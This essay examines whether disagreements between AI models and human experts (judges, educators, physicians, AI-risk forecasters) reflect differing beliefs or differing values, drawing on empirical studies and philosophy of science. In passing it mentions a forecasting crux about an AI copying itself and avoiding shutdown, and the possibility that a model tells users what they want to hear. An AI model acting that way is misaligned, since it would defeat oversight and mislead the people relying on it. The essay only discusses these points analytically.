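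Relationships are the only topic on which values and definitions cause more conflict than their share of the premises would predict. But this debate has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and neither excess is statistically significant. Because each conclusion appears in many pairs, the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling conclusions. A standard t-test that treated all 255 pairs as independent would have made the excess of conflicts rooted in definitions look highly significant.

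Opposing views also contradict each other less often in the debate on relationships than in the other two. The models classified 26% of the opposed pairs on relationships as contradictory, compared with 82% on existential risk. One person could hold both views in the remaining pairs, for instance that AI companions comfort some lonely people and that they draw others away from their friends.

### Kuyda and Huberman

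One pair from the debate on relationships appears to disagree only about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, argued that people feel lonely when nobody deeply understands them. She said that 80% of conversations with Replika make users feel better immediately, and that companies should measure and improve such effects. She concluded that conversational AI could become the most scalable tool for improving how people feel.

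Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, was worried about AI in human relationships. His chain of reasoning has only three premises: AI personas increasingly populate dating platforms, he values and prefers real human interaction, and replacing it with AI in dating is undesirable. He never stated the third, so the models supplied it.

The models found three conflicts between Kuyda and Huberman, two of them root conflicts, and labelled all three evaluative. According to Koçak and colleagues, Huberman doesn't contest Kuyda's evidence that users feel less lonely, but questions whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good she claims to measure. If that is right, better measurements wouldn't resolve their disagreement, just as John and his mother could agree on the dangers of football and still disagree about whether he should play.

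The evidence for this reading is rather weak. Kuyda and Huberman appeared in different episodes, and nothing in his argument suggests he had her figures in mind. He neither disputes nor accepts them. The models matched Kuyda's claim that a chatbot can make users feel deeply understood against Huberman's preference for real human interaction, but these premises aren't really incompatible. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening, and would much rather talk to his wife, could agree with both. To find a disagreement in attitude, we would need to know whether Kuyda would accept fewer human relationships in exchange for less loneliness, and she doesn't say so in her argument.

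The comparison of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio has the same weakness. Both expect automation to eliminate jobs. The models classified Altman's forecast that society and individuals will become much richer and Dalio's claim that automation produces wealth gaps as a causal conflict. These could both be true, because if everyone's wealth doubled, the gaps would double too. The models also classified Altman's approval of moving people into better jobs and Dalio's view that inequality threatens social stability as an evaluative conflict, though few people would reject either statement. Altman and Dalio may well disagree about how large the gaps will be, or how much they matter compared with general prosperity. The chains don't include those quantities, and similar quantities determined which recommendation was right in the operation example.

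### Values that nobody states

Speakers left 42.5% of the evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9% of the premises about current facts. The models inferred the unstated premises by assuming that each speaker meant to argue coherently and adding whatever the argument seemed to need. Koçak and colleagues offer this inference as a defence against the charge that their method misses conflicts over values. The defence is partial because several premises can usually fill the same gap.

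Suppose a surgeon says, "Eight in ten patients survive, so we should operate." An analyst could supply the unstated premise that a longer life is good, which the hospital's model also accepts, or that two more years are worth three months of severe pain, which the model rejects. The first is a safer guess because almost everyone believes it, but an analyst who always makes the safe guess will conclude that the two sides share their values. The method therefore probably understates disagreement in attitude, at least where speakers don't state their tradeoffs.

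LeCun and Yampolskiy may be an example. Koçak and colleagues say that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, which is surely true, but neither man's chain contains an evaluative premise. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. A reader could accept both conclusions and still have to decide how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of advanced AI. If one of the two men would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk and the other wouldn't, they would also disagree in attitude, but their chains would be the same as they are now.

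Disputes about what counts as evidence are also hard to label. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that warnings of AI catastrophe lack testable hypotheses, while Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific way in which an AI might escape control. The models labelled the dispute over testability factual in one comparison of the two guests, but the researchers classed a similar complaint as evaluative in another. They acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for disagreement about what evidence should persuade people.

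Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, so the models seem to have represented the arguments faithfully. But the students didn't check the later decisions about which premises conflicted. The main evidence that those decisions are reliable is that the models agreed with each other. In the debate on relationships, the DeepSeek and Claude models both found about 71% of the conflicts, and when they found the same one, they agreed on its type 87% of the time. They could still both be wrong where they agree, as I think they would be about the widower.

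Even a perfect map of the arguments would leave out reasons the speakers kept to themselves. Koçak and colleagues say that the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that produced their opinions. A guest may have reached a conclusion on instinct years ago and found the premises later. One way to check whether a premise matters to someone is to ask what they would conclude if it were false.

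### Eight weeks of trying to agree

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, put questions of that kind to people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The paper defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting world events. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

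This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The participants read background material, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited policymakers' and the public's growing response to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

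The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their forecasts about 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, a participant estimated how likely the event was and what chance of catastrophe they would expect if it happened. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

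It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 95% is about values, partly because of how averages work. Suppose Petra puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and Simon puts it at 1%, a gap of 24 points. Both think there is a 20% chance that testers will find the dangerous ability. If they do, Petra will move to 45% and Simon to 5%. If they don't, Petra will move to 20% and Simon to 0%. The gap will be 40 points in the first case and 20 in the second, so on average it will be

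$$0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 20 = 24,$$

the same as it is now. Whenever two people give an event the same probability, learning whether it happens cannot narrow the expected gap between them. This is true even if the answer matters enormously to both of them. A crux can do so only if they make different predictions about it, so the small figure may just mean that the two groups expected similar things before 2030, or that they would interpret them differently.

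Much of the disagreement was about the more distant future. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant work by 2100, with medians of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

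Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to broader differences in outlook. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many less intelligent species. These differences affect what each side learns from the same evidence, so more evidence may reduce the disagreement more slowly than one would expect.

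Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent support for their finding that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and forecasts. I don't think it supports that finding much, because the organisers chose the participants for their different probabilities and then asked them to explain the gap. Two people who give the same event different probabilities disagree in belief, whatever they value. Participants could have disagreed just as strongly about how much risk is tolerable, but their forecasts wouldn't have shown it.

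One sceptic's comment suggests that some sceptics and their opponents agreed more in attitude than their numbers imply. The sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. This sceptic's decision threshold is therefore below 1%, and an opponent who said 25% might want the same policies.

### When the facts are agreed

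Stevenson held that two people could share all their beliefs and still disagree in attitude. To show that this happens, someone would have to find people who agree on the relevant facts and see whether they still disagree. Brandt tried this in his 1954 study of the Hopi of Arizona.

Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. Brandt's informants saw nothing much wrong with this, while most white Americans he knew would have condemned it. He looked for a difference in belief that might explain the disagreement, such as the Hopi thinking that birds feel no pain or that animals are rewarded after death. He found no such belief, and if anything the Hopi thought of animals as closer to humans than white Americans did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes to the suffering of animals.

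Michele Moody-Adams, another philosopher, objected in 1997 that such a study can't establish this. Brandt himself accepted that people disagree about an act in this basic way only if they understand the act in the same way. But an outsider who asks about pain and the afterlife may miss the belief that matters, perhaps one about what the game teaches children or about the birds' place in the world, and there is always another belief to ask about. Moody-Adams also warned against treating the views of a few informants as those of an entire people, since members of any society argue among themselves about its customs.

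Experiments on honour come closer to holding the facts fixed. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett wanted to know why white men in the American South committed certain kinds of violence more often than those in the North. In one experiment, a man bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. The southerners showed a larger rise in stress hormones than the northerners. In another, employers received a letter from a job applicant who admitted he had fought and killed a man who boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. Southern employers tended to reply more sympathetically than northern ones, although both groups responded about equally to an applicant who had stolen cars.

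As Tersman explains, Cohen and Nisbett traced the difference to the herding communities that many early southern settlers came from. A herder known for violent revenge was less likely to lose his cattle to thieves. Doris and Alexandra Plakias used these findings to present the culture of honor as a likely case of radical disagreement. Northern and southern employers had read the same letter, and neither group seemed ignorant or confused about anything important.

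Moody-Adams's objection is still partly persuasive here. The southern employers may have believed that a man who kills over such an insult is unlikely to do it again, which is a forecast. A southerner may also think that a man who ignores an insult will be insulted more, and this may be true where he lives. Tersman describes a similar point about polygamy, which societies might judge differently because their conditions differ, even if they accept the same basic principles.

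But the objection sets too strict a standard if it requires us to rule out every possible difference in belief. Nobody can list all of another person's beliefs, so by that standard we could never show that two people agree on the facts about anything. Even if Brandt can't prove that no hidden belief explains the Hopi's view of the game, his critics can't just assume that one does. It seems more reasonable to check the most likely factual explanations and become more confident that the disagreement is in attitude as each one fails. By that standard, Brandt's study and the honour experiments moderately support the idea that some disagreements in attitude would remain even if people agreed on the facts.

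Another reply to them is that the people involved have the same values. C. D. Meyers made a claim of this kind in 2013, and *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, rejects it. Whether the reply succeeds depends largely on what it means to have the same values. Northerners and southerners probably all value both personal safety and self-respect, but they can still disagree in attitude if they would give up different amounts of one for the other, as the surgeons and the hospital's model do with pain and survival.

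### When one side is a machine

Brandt's test is easier to run on an AI model than on a community. The hospital can give the model and the surgeons the same survival rate, recovery time and patient history. If the model still advises against operating, the hospital can add facts one at a time, such as the chance of chronic pain or the quality of local aftercare, and see whether any changes the advice. The hospital can also start each test with a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of earlier questions, whereas a surgeon would remember them and might want to seem consistent.

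Moody-Adams's difficulty still applies, because a model has been trained on far more text than any informant has read, and nobody can list everything it has learned. It may have learned from patients' online accounts that the recovery usually takes longer than surgeons say, and may rely on that even though the prompt gives three months. A persistent disagreement would then seem to be about values when it was caused by a belief about recovery times.

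The hospital can also test whether a model's advice depends on the reasons it gives. If the model gives the risk of a stroke as its reason for opposing the operation, the hospital can state in the prompt that this patient has no such risk. If the advice doesn't change, either the model doubts the statement or the risk of a stroke wasn't needed for its conclusion. Rosenberg's participants had to predict how they would react to new information, but a hospital can give the model the information and see whether its advice changes.

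A missing premise is also easier to ask about. Koçak and colleagues couldn't go back to their guests, so they had AI models infer what the guests had left unsaid. The hospital can ask its model directly whether two more years are worth three months of severe pain, though, as with a stated probability, it would need to check the answer against the model's choices in other cases. It would be unwise to have another copy of the same model fill in the gaps, because that copy might attribute its own weighting of pain and survival to the surgeon too, and so hide the difference the hospital was looking for.

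An adversarial collaboration between surgeons and a model could fail if the model tends to tell users what they want to hear. It might adopt the surgeons' view within minutes, without any new evidence about survival or pain, whereas the participants in the 2023 collaboration argued for weeks and barely changed their minds. The hospital could test whether an argument itself changed the model's conclusion by presenting the same argument to a fresh copy without revealing which side the surgeons were on.

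## What have comparisons of AI models with human experts found?

Researchers have mostly compared models with experts by giving a model cases that the experts had already decided. Both then work from the same file, so neither has information about the case that the other lacks. They can still disagree about matters the file leaves open. Legal cases are more complicated because judges have beliefs about both what happened and what the law requires, and they may or may not want to follow the law.

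### A war-crimes appeal

Some of the most careful comparisons come from law, where scholars had already run controlled experiments on judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges (32 according to an abstract of the paper, 31 according to later work) a lightly modified version of a real appeal before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges had 55 minutes and briefs that focused on one easily understood point of law. Spamann and Klöhn varied only whether a rather weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which had no legal bearing on the appeal.

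The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, although law professors had expected it to matter more than the defendant. The rates at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, but with only about sixteen judges for each defendant, that figure has a wide margin of error. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other points of law and policy, but not the defendant's character. An analyst who sorted the judges' premises the way Koçak and colleagues sorted those of podcast guests would have found a debate about law and missed the factor that seems to have influenced the verdicts.

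In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report that the same experiment on 91 students at elite US law schools gave the opposite result. The students followed the precedent, and sympathy made little difference to their decisions.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which decided it much as the students had. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy didn't. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the paper that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes two of the attempts. When they told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it acknowledged the defendant's sympathetic features but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. When they asked it to predict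 how a panel of judges would rule, it still followed the precedent.

The request for a prediction raises a purely factual question. If real judges respond to sympathy as they did in 2016, then GPT-4o had a false belief about judges, which the law professors shared. The instruction to consider sympathy is harder to interpret. GPT-4o set the defendant's character aside, which may reflect how much weight it gives to legal rules or a belief about what those rules allow. A few failed prompts can't establish the summary's conclusion that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, since further training might have changed the decisions quite easily.

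The experiment is consistent with several explanations of why the judges and GPT-4o differed. The judges may have cared about the defendant while GPT-4o prioritized the rules, which would be a disagreement in attitude. But a judge may also treat a defendant's background as evidence, for example that a man who seems decent may be less dangerous. That judge is relying on a factual premise that GPT-4o may not share. Another judge may believe that the law leaves room for leniency. A third may not have noticed that the defendant's background influenced him, and would disown the influence if somebody pointed it out. He would still have an attitude in Stevenson's broad sense, but it wouldn't be a premise in any argument he would give.

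It would help to ask each judge both what the law requires and how they would decide the case. If a judge thinks the law requires reversal and GPT-4o answers that it requires affirmance, they disagree in belief. A judge who agrees with GPT-4o about the law but decides the other way disagrees with it in attitude. Judges might be reluctant to admit this in writing, though, given what they left out of their written reasons.

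### Which state's law applies?

Posner and Saran's second comparison used a question with a more definite answer. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. Each judge imagined sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to choose whether the law of Kansas or of Nebraska governed the claim. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which looks to the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived. The answers they counted as correct were therefore these:

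| Court | Accident in Kansas, parties live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

They also made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. That gave eight versions of the case, with about eight judges on each.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5. It chose the legally correct state 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, also reports that the judges were right just over half the time and that GPT-5 made no errors. Sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges or GPT-5, so it can't explain why almost half of these judges picked the other state, whatever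 happened in the war-crimes appeal.

The judges' score of 52% is about what they would have got by tossing coins, but a group of judges with firm, differing habits could get the same score without guessing. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, averaging 50%. A judge who always preferred Kansas law, perhaps because he thought it fairer to injured people, would also be right half the time.

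The judges followed the law somewhat more often in Wyoming than in South Dakota. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it fits the common view that firm rules constrain judges more than loose standards do. But Wyoming's rule always pointed to the place of the accident, while South Dakota's standard always pointed to the parties' home. If judges think the place of the accident is the natural choice, they will appear to obey the rule more than the standard. Klerman and Spamann acknowledge this problem with the design.

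Wyoming also provides the best evidence of plain error, because its rule leaves almost nothing to weigh. Every judge was right in two of the four Wyoming versions, but some judges got the others wrong. In South Dakota, a judge who chose the "wrong" state may have been using discretion that the standard allows. Computertrends reports that Posner and Saran don't conclude that the judges were careless, because what looks like inconsistency under a standard may be a deliberate effort to avoid a bad result.

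Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's score of 100%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50% each. The weaker models probably scored lower because they misunderstood the doctrine or the facts, not because they have a more relaxed attitude to the law. If so, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 disagree in belief, and GPT-5's perfect record owes at least as much to competence as to any formalist outlook. The same may be true of its lead over the judges, who normally have clerks to research technical points for them.

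### Formalists, realists and the scoring standard

Legal scholars have argued for about a century over whether judges should decide cases strictly by the law, as GPT-5 does. Formalists think a judge's job is to find the applicable law and apply it. On their view, a judge who favours a sympathetic defendant is wrong even if he knows the law perfectly, because sympathy shouldn't count. Realists think judges have always decided partly by their sense of justice and of the likely consequences, whatever they write in their opinions. Many realists also think this is often good. On their view, GPT-4o missed a relevant consideration that experienced judges noticed.

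Posner leans towards the realists. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which he noted that law students are formalists too, and asked whether anybody would want them as judges. The question is weak evidence against formalism, because students have never run a trial or watched a witness lie, which is reason enough not to appoint them. Their respect for precedent could be the one thing that would make them better at the job.

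Posner also attributes the models' formalism to their training on judges' opinions. The models learn what he calls the "official story" of law, in which rules settle cases, without access to the judges' real motives. The 2016 experiment supports his view of judges, whose opinions left out the defendant's character. His explanation accounts well for a model that ignores sympathy, but it does little to explain why GPT-5 could apply South Dakota's standard when GPT-4.1, which presumably learned from much the same opinions, often couldn't.

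According to a Washington Post article excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the war-crimes result highlights either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom". The experiments can't decide between these, because the scores depend on a standard that someone has to choose beforehand. Posner and Saran scored the choice-of-law answers by the letter of the law, so every departure counted as an error, and GPT-5 scored highest. If they had scored models by how closely their totals resembled the judges', GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout would have come out on top, because their 50% almost matches the judges' 52%. A realist wouldn't take that match as evidence of judicial wisdom, because a realist cares about which cases a judge departs in and why. To score that, the scorers would need to know in which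 cases departing was right, so they would first have to settle the dispute about values.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a 2026 sentencing study, compared the sentences that models and judges gave with the judges' average sentence. Every model came closer to the average than the judges did. The researchers grant that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they treat the average as a minimal benchmark and conclude that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

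That conclusion depends on why the judges differ. Suppose three judges sentence the same burglar to two, four and nine years. The average sentence is five years, and the judges miss it by three, one and four years, an average of about 2.7. A model that recommends three years misses by only two, so it counts as more accurate than the judges are on average. If the harshest judge overestimates how often burglars reoffend, averaging his sentence with the others may correct his mistake. But if he just thinks burglary deserves more punishment, the average is a compromise between the judges' values, and a model that comes close to it is moderate rather than accurate.

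*The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, from Vanderbilt Law School, describes an experiment with 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on efficient breach, in which a party breaks a contract to take a more profitable offer and can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Since the question stipulates full compensation, the two models are unlikely to be disagreeing about whether the other side will lose out, and the gap looks like a disagreement in attitude about keeping promises. But it could also reflect a disagreement in belief, if Claude expected the client to lose future business by breaking its word and GPT-5 didn't. The comparison is between models, so it doesn't show which of them departs from what most contract lawyers would advise.

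Models do not always give stable verdicts. Posner's lecture mentioned a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested models on this kind of legal interpretation, where the issue is how an ordinary speaker would understand the words. Changing the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with human judgments. If a model calls the trampoline landscaping in one format but not in another, its disagreement with a judge needn't reflect a belief about the word or a view about who should pay.

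### Educators and GPT-5.1

The legal experiments compare a model with divided experts, but they measure that division only by its effect on the totals. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) set out to measure it directly with a Delphi study, in which experts give their opinions, see how the group answered, and then reconsider. Ten experts at a workshop drew up 48 principles for AI in teaching, such as tolerating errors and promoting critical thinking. A panel of 23 then rated each principle's importance from 1 to 9. Autenrieth counted a principle as agreed if at least 70% of the panel rated it 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. Of the 48 principles, 29 met both criteria. Seventeen experts answered a further round about the disputed ones.

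Autenrieth wrote three short scenarios for each principle: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. He paired each of the 144 scenarios with every other, had GPT-5.1 make 102,960 forced choices between them, and fitted utilities to those choices using Mazeika and colleagues' method. GPT-5.1's choices were very consistent. Only 22 of 10,000 sampled triples of scenarios formed a cycle, and the fitted utilities predicted 92.79% of the pairs.

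GPT-5.1's preferences mostly matched the experts' where the experts agreed. It gave the highest utility to a scenario in which an AI automatically adapts its material for learners with impaired vision, and the lowest to one in which an AI portrays Western culture as superior. Autenrieth finds that GPT-5.1 still took definite positions where the experts disagreed. The panel did not reach agreement on any of the four principles about emotion and aesthetic experience, yet GPT-5.1 preferred scenarios from that section in 60% of their comparisons, a higher rate than for any other section.

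The 60% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes the scenarios that contradict the principles. A section can do well because GPT-5.1 strongly prefers its good scenarios, or because its bad scenarios are only mildly bad. None of the five scenarios with the highest utilities or the five with the lowest came from the emotional section. The worldview section had a scenario in the top five, but it also contained the one about Western superiority, and the section won only 50% of its comparisons. The emotional section may have done well because it contains fewer things that GPT-5.1 firmly rejects, rather than because GPT-5.1 gives emotion special priority.

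The experts and GPT-5.1 also answered different kinds of questions. An expert could give a 9 to every principle she liked, and for most sections the median rating was 9. GPT-5.1 had to choose one scenario over another each time. An expert who gives top marks to both creativity and accessibility hasn't said which she would give up for the other, so we can't tell from her ratings whether she would make the same tradeoffs as the model.

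Autenrieth asked the 17 remaining experts to choose between an AI that comforts a stressed learner directly and one that recognises the stress and refers the learner to a person. One preferred direct comfort, eight preferred referral, and eight said both matter, depending on the context. GPT-5.1's choices favoured scenarios with emotional responsiveness and moments of sudden insight. But a tutor that notices a child's distress and fetches a teacher is also being responsive. Unless GPT-5.1 was given the same choice between comfort and referral, we can't tell whether its preference matched that of the expert who chose comfort or the eight who chose referral.

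A second supposed divergence concerns neutrality. GPT-5.1's choices went strongly against false balance (a utility of −6.28) and favoured separating facts from opinions (+5.15). Among the experts, five wanted an AI to pass on values actively, three wanted it to stay neutral, and nine thought both were important. But an expert who wants an AI to be neutral about values could also object to it presenting a scientific consensus as one opinion among many. The experts disagreed mainly over a value premise, while GPT-5.1's choices may have been about how to present facts.

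An evenly split panel has no shared view for a model to diverge from, and any definite answer will conflict with some of the experts. Autenrieth partly recognises this, saying that GPT-5.1's positions on contested matters aren't wrong and fall within reasonable disagreement. He asks instead what developers should train a model towards when experts are divided, which is a good question regardless of what the 60% figure means.

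Some of the experts' disagreement was factual. Just over half the panel had basic concerns about AI and emotion, including doubts about whether software can process feelings well and fears that it might manipulate learners. Evidence could bear on both. Others worried about authenticity, as Huberman seemed to when he said he preferred real human interaction. The panel reached agreement on two other disputed principles once Autenrieth illustrated them with concrete examples, which suggests that some experts had merely understood the wording differently. GPT-5.1 answered A or B each time and did not predict how a child would respond. It might favour encouragement because it expects children to learn more that way, or because it values their comfort for its own sake.

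Autenrieth lists several limits of his study. He tested one model, at one time, in German, on scenarios from German educational debate, and choices between short descriptions may not predict how GPT-5.1 would actually teach. The panel was small, and its members could nominate others. None of them ranked a teaching profile based on achievement first, and 81.8% ranked it last. Parents or school inspectors might have ranked it differently. GPT-5.1 also could not decline to choose. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o that option, its preferences between countries disappeared.

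### Triage and hidden values in medicine

In 2024, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School compared his own triage decisions with those of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. According to Harvard Magazine, he took 200 pairs of patients from 1,000 simulated cases and decided whom to prioritise, whom to defer and whom to send to the emergency room, then gave the same pairs to the models. All three did well on straightforward pairs but agreed with him much less often on ambiguous ones, especially when both patients had urgent needs. Gemini came closest to his decisions.

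Kohane and the models had the same patient descriptions, so their disagreements came from how they judged them. In a hard pair, Kohane might expect the older patient to deteriorate first, while Claude expects the younger one to. Or they might make the same forecast but give different weight to the years of life the younger patient could lose. Kohane could have distinguished these possibilities by writing down each patient's chance of dying while waiting and asking the models to do the same. He was also, in his own phrase, a "one-person expert panel", so a model that disagreed with him may have agreed with most of his colleagues.

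Kohane then showed the models some of his own decisions as a guide. GPT-4 became more consistent and agreed with him more, but Claude's decisions moved further from his and from its own earlier ones. One possible reason is that an expert's decision depends on both his forecasts and his priorities, and a sample decision doesn't show them separately. If Kohane chose the older patient only because of a worrying blood pressure, a model may infer that he puts older people first.

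*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a paper in *NEJM AI* by Kohane and others, including the legal scholar Susan Wolf, proposes labels that would reveal the values in medical AI tools. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* explains that some tools may put saving money first, while others favour patients' autonomy or aggressive treatment. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* adds that such priorities may come from financial incentives or institutions' aims rather than from clinical reasoning. Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorise care across the whole system could redirect billions of dollars.

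Labelling a tool accurately would require a test that separates its values from its estimates. A cancer tool labelled as favouring aggressive treatment may give great weight to a few extra months of life, which a patient who shares that priority would want to know. Or it may overestimate how many patients gain those months, in which case it needs correcting. GPT-4's changing advice in the growth-hormone case would be hard to label for the same reason.

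Kohane's Human Values Project will compare models' decisions with those of different communities, from the Indian countryside to Chinese and American cities, and test whether developers can adjust models to local clinical values. Here too, communities with the same values may make different decisions. A rural doctor several hours from the nearest surgeon may send a patient with stomach pain to hospital sooner than a city doctor would, because waiting is more dangerous there. If the researchers adjusted a model to treat early referral as a local value, it might keep referring patients early even after a hospital opened nearby.

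Two other studies from 2026 come closer to holding the relevant beliefs fixed. Brownstein, Balicer and colleagues chose cases in which medical values conflict, so disagreement over them is more likely to be about values than disagreement over Kohane's triage pairs is. A model and a physician could still have different beliefs about, say, whether a patient who refuses treatment will regret it. Gandhi and Balas held the stated medical facts fixed but tested only a model. The natural next step is to give pairs like theirs, with the prognosis stated as a number, to a panel of physicians as well as a model. If the physicians and the model accept the same numbers and still choose different patients, the case for a disagreement in attitude would be much stronger.

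## Do values enter the factual part of a judgment?

A study that gave physicians and a model the same numerical prognosis would separate beliefs from attitudes by design. Experts rarely separate them in their work. A guideline panel usually writes that a drug prevents strokes, or that nobody has shown it does, and readers take this as a statement of fact. But the panel can't be certain either way, so its members had to decide how much evidence was enough. Some philosophers of science think this decision is a value judgment.

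### How sure is sure enough?

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the best-known version of the argument. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that it is probable enough. How probable it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists required before accepting that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

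Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk", a term that covers both accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one.

Rudner thought the usual arguments for his conclusion were weak. People had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have prejudices. Defenders of value-free science could answer that the choice of problem comes before the science starts, and that prejudice is a fault good scientists try to minimise. Neither answer works against Rudner's own argument, because a researcher who decides how much evidence to demand is doing science, and may be doing it well.

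### Reporting the probability instead

The premise that scientists accept hypotheses at all is easier to attack. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, asked how sure we should be that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis doesn't mention what the vaccine is for. A physician inoculating children needs more confidence than a vet inoculating pet monkeys, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will apply the wrong standard for at least one of them. Even the stricter standard would be wrong for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both the same probability and let each combine it with their own utilities.

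Rudner had anticipated this objection. He wrote that determining that a hypothesis has probability $p$ is just accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is $p$, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgments. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis any more than they should accept any other.

Jeffrey seems to be right about belief. A pharmacologist can be 93% confident of something without first accepting a claim about her own confidence. If she had to, she would also need to accept a claim about that claim, and so on, and she would never believe anything. But publishing a number is an act, and she has to decide whether 0.93 is reliable enough to print, or whether to check her calculations again or give a range. The harm an error could do bears on that decision, though usually less than it would if she had to answer yes or no, since printing 0.93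 when the right figure is 0.91 will mislead few people.

Later critics have mostly sided with Jeffrey on the original argument. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, says the argument shows only that scientists make ethical judgments as members of society, and that most of the hypotheses they assess have no grave consequences. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the criticism but argues that scientists who advise policymakers still can't avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

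Norton's point about consequences is true of a lot of science, but some consequences are indirect. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a prediction challenge whose low scores suggest that people's life outcomes are hard to predict. Nobody has to act on that conclusion straight away, but if it is wrong, governments may end up with less effective policies. Wrongly concluding that outcomes are predictable could lead them to waste money on algorithms that don't work.

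### One belief, two verdicts

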